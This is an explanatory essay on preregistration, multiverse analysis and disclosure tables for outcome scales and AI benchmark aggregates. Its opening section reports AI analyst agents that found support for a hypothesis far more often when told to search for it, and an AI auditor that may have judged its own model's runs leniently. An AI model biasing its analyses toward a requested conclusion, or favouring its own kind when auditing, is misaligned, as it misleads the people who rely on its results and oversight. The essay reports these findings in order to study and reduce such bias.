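A computer can recompute 72 averages almost instantly, but many decisions require new code, so large multiverses used to take a lot of work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave this work to AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, then did the whole analysis by itself. The experiment had 4,946 runs across three datasets, four language models from 2025 and five sets of instructions. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and approved 67% of them.

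Even the approved analyses disagreed, and in a study of television news and political views they differed on the direction of the effect as well as its size. Agents told to search hard for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

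The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the strongest instructions to find support, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, and rejected that model's work least often. This could be because that model's analyses were better or because the auditor was lenient toward them.

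Agents make it easier for a developer to try thousands of versions of a composite score and publish a favourable one. They also make it easier for outsiders to check the published score. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written method from an earlier study of football referees and let them fill in the missing details. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that those details did not matter much. A reviewer could do the same with the published description of a benchmark aggregate, and a wide spread in the resulting scores would show that the description leaves out something important.

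Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, argue that making sense of thousands of analyses is now the bottleneck. They report that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from the agents' work did not fit the categories prepared in advance. Their system instead builds the list of decisions from the agents' code and flags any missing from the written report. It also lets people review an option without seeing how it would change the result, which makes it harder to reject options because of their results.

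### Objections to multiverse analysis

The analyst also chooses what goes into a multiverse analysis. Leaving out log-odds in the example would lower C's share of first places from 44% to 25% and raise B's from 40% to 56%. Rohrer and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind. Orben and Przybylski analysed three datasets in many ways and concluded that digital technology has only a small association with adolescents' wellbeing. Twenge and colleagues made different choices with the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' wellbeing.

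Listing the versions let each side see which choices the other had made, but it did not settle that dispute. An analyst can limit the problem by registering the options beforehand, explaining every exclusion and publishing the code so that critics can add or remove options. The choice of options is still subjective, and experts who share a habit may all overlook the same alternative.

Poorly justified versions can also obscure the results of well-justified ones. Rohrer and colleagues cite Auspurg's reanalysis of a political science study that had reported very unstable results. Much of the variation came from models that were no longer justified once Auspurg settled on a single research question. Similarly, a safety score with bias tests and one without them measure different constructs, so a difference between them is little evidence of how robust either one is.

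The usual reply is to run a separate multiverse for each question and include only defensible analyses. Rohrer and colleagues make an exception for critiques of published work, where they think it can be fair to combine different questions in one multiverse if the original researchers could plausibly have switched between them. They also worry that hundreds of analyses can look more convincing than they are, since few readers can check each one. They still consider the method valuable, as long as nobody expects it to remove the uncertainty it shows.

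Olsson-Collentine and colleagues recommend naming one preferred version in advance and publishing the multiverse beside it. If the preferred version of the example put C first, readers would also learn that another model leads in 40 of the 72 versions.

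## Registering and reporting how a score was built

Preregistration helps only with the choices that the plan settles. If the plan is vague, an analyst who names a preferred version of a score in advance can still reinterpret it later. A disclosure table or a release of item-level data comes too late to prevent a convenient choice, but it lets readers find and reverse it.

### A plan that settles the scoring

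Wicherts and colleagues want a registered plan to be specific, precise and exhaustive. It should describe every step from hypothesis to report, allow only one reading of each step, and rule out any other steps. A plan that names only a scale, such as the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, falls well short of this. It would allow 18 different scores (3 × 2 × 3) if there were three options for dropping weak items (none, one or two), two for the answer categories (keep or collapse them) and three for combining the items (a sum, an item response model or a principal component).

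Wicherts and colleagues call "only" the key word in an analysis plan. A plan to test the mean of ten items leaves room to test the mean of eight as well, unless it says that only the ten-item mean will be tested. They also recommend writing the analysis code in advance and running it once on the collected data. To write the code, researchers have to settle details that they could leave out of a written description.

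The entries below would settle the main choices for a loneliness scale and a capability index. The cut-offs are examples, not recommendations.

| Choice | Outcome scale | Benchmark aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Items | All eight questions of a named version, in the published wording | Five named benchmarks, with version numbers |
| Scoring | 1 to 4 points per answer, with questions 3 and 6 reversed | Share of questions correct on the first attempt, with a named grader |
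| Exclusions | Drop a question only if more than 20% of people skip it before treatment | Drop a question only if two reviewers who cannot see model scores find its official answer wrong |
| Number of factors | One total, whatever a factor analysis of the new data suggests | One total only if parallel analysis of last year's results, with one row per base model, keeps one factor |
| Weights | Equal | 20% per benchmark, on a fixed scale from 0 to 100 |
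| Missing data | Average the answers if a person gives at least six of the eight | No rank for a model that lacks any of the five scores |
| Primary score | Mean at week 12; only this score tests the main hypothesis | Mean of the five; only this score decides the ranking |

Registered reports go further, because a journal has reviewers assess the plan before data collection and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Reviewers can point out an unsettled scoring rule while the researchers can still fix it, and the researchers have less reason to search for a significant score. More than two dozen journals offered this format in 2016, according to Wicherts and colleagues. A conference could do the same for a new index by reviewing the formula before anyone runs the models.

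### Six questions about a measure

Many published studies leave out even basic facts about their measures. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, give researchers six questions to answer:

1. What is the construct?
2. Why and how did you select the measure?
3. Which measure did you use?
4. How did you turn the responses into a score?
5. Did you modify the scale, and if so, how and why?
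6. Did you create the measure for this study?

The answer to the third question needs to include the version of the scale. The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, for example, has versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items. For the fourth question, researchers list the items in each score, any recoding of answers and how they calculated the score. For the fifth, they state whether they changed the scale before or after collecting data.

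Flake and Fried cite a review of 433 scales in a leading psychology journal. The researchers who used the scales gave no source for 40% of them and did not report the number of items for 19%. In a large replication project, 34 of 43 questionnaire scales appeared to be the original researchers' own creations, with no evidence of validity. Readers cannot tell whether such a scale is missing an item, because they have no published version to compare it with.

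Flake and Fried acknowledge that answering all six questions does not make a measure valid. Even with those answers, readers need to see the score with an omitted item put back to know how much leaving it out affected the result.

### A disclosure table for every item

Researchers can report how they built a score in a table with one row for each item they measured. Suppose a trial of a befriending programme has 100 people in each group and asks six questions about loneliness, with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of questions. The researchers report a scale of three questions, on which the programme reduces loneliness by 0.39 standard deviations (p = 0.006). The table would also show the effects on the three omitted questions, which are 0.05, −0.05 and 0.20.

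| Item | Status | Reason | Decision date | Results known? | Effect with item restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks companionship | Kept | In the plan | 3 February | No | 0.39, as reported |
| Feels left out | Kept | In the plan | 3 February | No | 0.39, as reported |
| Feels isolated | Kept | In the plan | 3 February | No | 0.39, as reported |
| Spends time alone | Omitted | People read it in different ways before treatment | 20 March | No | 0.37 (p = 0.009) |
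| Has no one to turn to | Omitted | Overlaps with companionship | 14 October | Yes | 0.32 (p = 0.024) |
| Feels unhappy alone | Omitted | Measures mood | 14 October | Yes | 0.29 (p = 0.043) |
| Both October omissions | | | | | 0.25 (p = 0.078) |
| All three omissions | | | | | 0.26 (p = 0.067) |

The result stays significant when any one item is restored, so a table without the last two rows would be falsely reassuring. The March omission is easy to defend because nobody had received the treatment yet and the item makes little difference. The October omissions also have plausible reasons, but the researchers already knew the results, and the finding is no longer significant when both items are restored.

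The same table works for a benchmark aggregate. Suppose a publisher reports that model A leads model B by 2.0 points on average over three benchmarks, with leads of 3, 4 and −1.

| Item | Status | Reason | Decision date | Results known? | A's lead with item restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Kept | In the plan | 5 May | No | 2.0, as reported |
| Coding | Kept | In the plan | 5 May | No | 2.0, as reported |
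| Mathematics | Kept | In the plan | 5 May | No | 2.0, as reported |
| General knowledge | Omitted | Both models score above 95% | 2 June | Yes | 1.25 |
| Long documents | Omitted | Grader rejects some correct answers | 2 June | Yes | 0.0 |
| Agent tasks | Omitted | Too expensive to run on B | 12 May | A's only | Unknown; zero if B scored 46 |
| General knowledge and long documents | | | | | −0.2 |

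B led by 1 point on general knowledge and by 6 on long documents, so restoring both puts B ahead. A faulty grader is a good reason to distrust a score, but the publisher could have repaired it and regraded both models. The publisher cannot calculate a combined result that includes the agent tasks because B has no score on them. But A scored 40, so readers can work out that B would need 46 to tie A overall.

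A dishonest researcher could leave an item out of the table. A registered item list makes this riskier, because anyone can compare it with the table.

### Four proposals for AI evaluation

AI developers often publish too little for outsiders to fill in such a table. Carro, Burnell and colleagues found in *PREP-Eval* that some of the largest developers say little in recent reports about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. In 2026, several groups proposed ways to improve this reporting.

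Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public database that combines existing scores with details of the models and benchmarks, so evaluators do not have to fill in another form. The database traces each score through up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite, a benchmark, a subset of its questions and a metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH can be traced to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a benchmark in the Artificial Analysis composite. This helps readers identify the parts of an aggregate, but to recalculate the total they also need the weights and the rule for missing data, which the five levels do not include.

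The database covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Only one party had reported scores for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. An analyst who builds an index from published scores often has no second source to check and, where there is one, may get a different total by using it.

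Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before a test to preregistration. PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro and colleagues, covers that stage. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a plan and register it before running anything. They can return to an earlier stage, but they document every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues warn that forms completed only after an evaluation can make questionable practices look respectable. They designed the protocol for any evaluator but expect it to help small and medium-sized teams most.

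*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for experiments that use AI models as participants, for example in economic games. Researchers register the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the rule for handling refused answers, and they disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This disclosure would be especially useful for benchmark aggregates, because an analyst can try many formulas on public scores and then register the one that gives the preferred ranking.

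To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models whose results agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 for comment until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A project seeking funding on Manifund reports that the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration, but the project promotes the same idea and so has an interest in that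 reading.

| Proposal | When evaluators use it | Main help with a composite | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | After publication | Traces a score to its parts | Working public site |
| PREP-Eval | Before and after the test | Dates the plan and records departures | Version 1.0; paper submitted for publication |
| Vaccaro's template | Before and after the experiment | Reveals what researchers tried first | Published at a 2026 machine learning conference |
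| NIST AI 800-2 | Throughout | Gives common guidance on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Voluntary; initial public draft |

NIST's notice, last updated on 10 February, does not announce a final version. An international network of government institutes has since issued its own guidance (NAAIMES, 2026), which includes a step for designing the protocol before running the evaluation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduced this guidance in July in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

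### Registering before the next model exists

Preregistration works in a trial because the data do not exist yet. With AI models, a researcher can run the whole analysis privately, register it and run it again. To address this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the full procedure and a set of eligible future models, then running the main analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

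Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which they knew there was no effect to find. In one, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Since the reviews predate public chatbots, the researchers assumed that people had written all of them. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time.

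They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. For each hack, they checked whether the same combination also worked on the next model released.

| Test | Hacks that failed on the next model | 95% interval |
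|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 32 of 44 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

These figures include models released before and after Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on 25 March 2026. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after that date, released on 31 March. When a simulated researcher deliberately registered the most promising hack, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of these hacks. Thomas and colleagues also created real effects by resampling the food diaries, and these appeared about as often on the next model as in a repeat test of the same model.

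The 53% threshold is lenient. With 100 pairs, random guessing would reach it about 31% of the time, whereas a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and settings (24%) crossed the threshold. Settings that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, so picking a successful hack gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next model, as the protocol intends. But the protocol did not bring the error rate down to 5%, so researchers still need a proper significance threshold.

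Waiting for a better model would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after registration still had at least one hacking configuration that a researcher free to search could have found.

Someone building a benchmark aggregate could follow the same protocol by registering the formula and then scoring the next eligible release. This is untested, since Thomas and colleagues studied only two labelling tasks. Registration would also be less convincing from an AI developer than from an outside publisher, because the developer can try the formula on its own model long before release.

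### Whether researchers follow their plans

Registered plans are often vague, and researchers often change them. Flake and Fried cite a study of clinical trials in psychology journals in which about one in three registrations lacked specific information about measurement. Another study found that researchers had changed the primary outcome in nearly a third of 89,204 registered studies after completing the registration. Researchers may have made some of those changes for good reasons or before anyone saw the results. The registry still preserves the original outcome, so readers can ask about the change.

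There is some evidence that registration reduces bias. Vaccaro cites several comparisons in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as would be expected if they reported results less selectively. But the researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may have been more careful anyway or tested less likely hypotheses. The GoBifo trial offers more direct evidence that a plan constrains a composite, because its researchers could build two opposite accounts from selected outcomes but had committed to an index of all of them.

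In AI research, the timing of a plan can be hard to verify. *Frontier Lag* registered the outcome it based on the Epoch index, including the rule for missing values, and lists its departures from the plan. It reports that the registration came before the preprint, but this alone doesn't show that the researchers chose the rule before seeing the results.

Following a plan strictly can also mean abandoning a study. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They first required its repeated rankings to correlate at 0.90 or more. The correlation was 0.40, and a second version of the judge failed a different test, so they stopped both times without testing their main hypothesis. They later concluded that the judge could never have met their thresholds, which a pilot with about 2%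 of the requests would have revealed. A threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor choice, as these were and as Zhu's 15-point threshold for economic benchmarks was.

### Item-level data and change logs

Readers can test choices that the researchers never considered if they have the results for each item. These are every participant's answers in a trial, with identifying details removed, or every model's result on each question in a benchmark. Readers can then restore an item, change the weights or run their own multiverse analysis. A table of 20 models and 2,500 questions has only 50,000 entries, so size is rarely an obstacle. The repository that supplies scores to Evaluation Cards already accepts results for individual questions.

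A change log extends the disclosure table to later revisions of the score. Each entry needs the date, the version number, the change and its reason, whether the publisher knew the scores when making the change, and the effect on every model. Users can help find mistakes. For example, the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Evaluation Cards site, lets anyone report a wrong or missing number and keeps a versioned record of its corrections.

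When a language model does the grading, the log should include more than the model's name. Zhu and Zhang sent identical requests to the same named model on different days, and agreement between its rankings was 0.78, compared with the 0.99 they required. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 across days, so the model was inconsistent even within a day. Their task made this worse than in ordinary grading, because the model had to rank ten candidates that were almost equally good. A publisher can check its own grader by having it regrade a fixed set of stored answers several times, then repeating this at every revision. If scores change between revisions by more than they vary between repeats, the grader has probably changed.

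After a revision, the publisher can also run the old and new versions of an index in parallel for a few months. If model A leads B by 3 points on the old version and trails by 1 on the new one, readers can see that the revision, rather than an improvement in B, reversed the order. The publisher has to run only the new tests on existing models, but it has to run both sets on new models, which adds to the cost. To limit the cost, it can score only the leading models and a few older ones on both versions.

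### Letting someone else build the score

Outside evaluators have less reason to favour a particular developer, but they still make many choices and can usually see public scores while making them. Wicherts and colleagues find it odd that researchers carefully hide the treatment groups from people who collect and code data, then let someone who benefits from a positive result analyse them. An index publisher could replace model names with codes while its staff choose the weights. The highest score might still reveal which model earned it, so choosing the weights from older models' results would be safer.

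Outside evaluators can also withhold test questions from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. This makes it harder to train on the answers, but NIST still has to choose the tasks and the scoring rule.

Some safety tests require model access or sensitive material that only the developer has, so outsiders depend on what the developer reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, sets out how developers can disclose their results. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

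### Objections to registration

Benchmarks change quickly, so a plan for a year-long index may be out of date within weeks. The publisher can register a rule for making changes, such as replacing a benchmark with the next one on a published list once models from five developers score above 95%. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans like this, for example switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Registering a plan for the next model also adds little delay. In Thomas and colleagues' study, the median wait for an eligible release between August 2025 and May 2026 was about ten days. No rule can anticipate every problem, so the publisher will sometimes have to depart from the plan, explain why and report the original score beside the new one.

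Publishing the test questions risks contamination, because developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. But readers can recalculate a score from question numbers and results without seeing the questions. The publisher can also release a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so that an auditor who later receives the file can check that it is the original. The hash doesn't show whether the questions are good, so the auditor still needs to read them, and a small public sample would give everyone else some idea of their quality.

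Researchers can game a registry by privately registering many plans and revealing only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted, a registration site, flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a delay. Both measures leave evidence, though they don't stop a determined cheat. Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make commitment more important because they make it easier to search for a favourable result. This answers the objection that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

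Exploration is necessary because researchers often discover that a question is faulty, or that a benchmark measures two abilities, only by looking at the data. Neither Vaccaro nor Wicherts and colleagues object to exploration if the report separates exploratory results from planned ones. Researchers can then register the revised score and test it on a new sample. Index publishers can try any number of formulas on current models before registering one for the next release.
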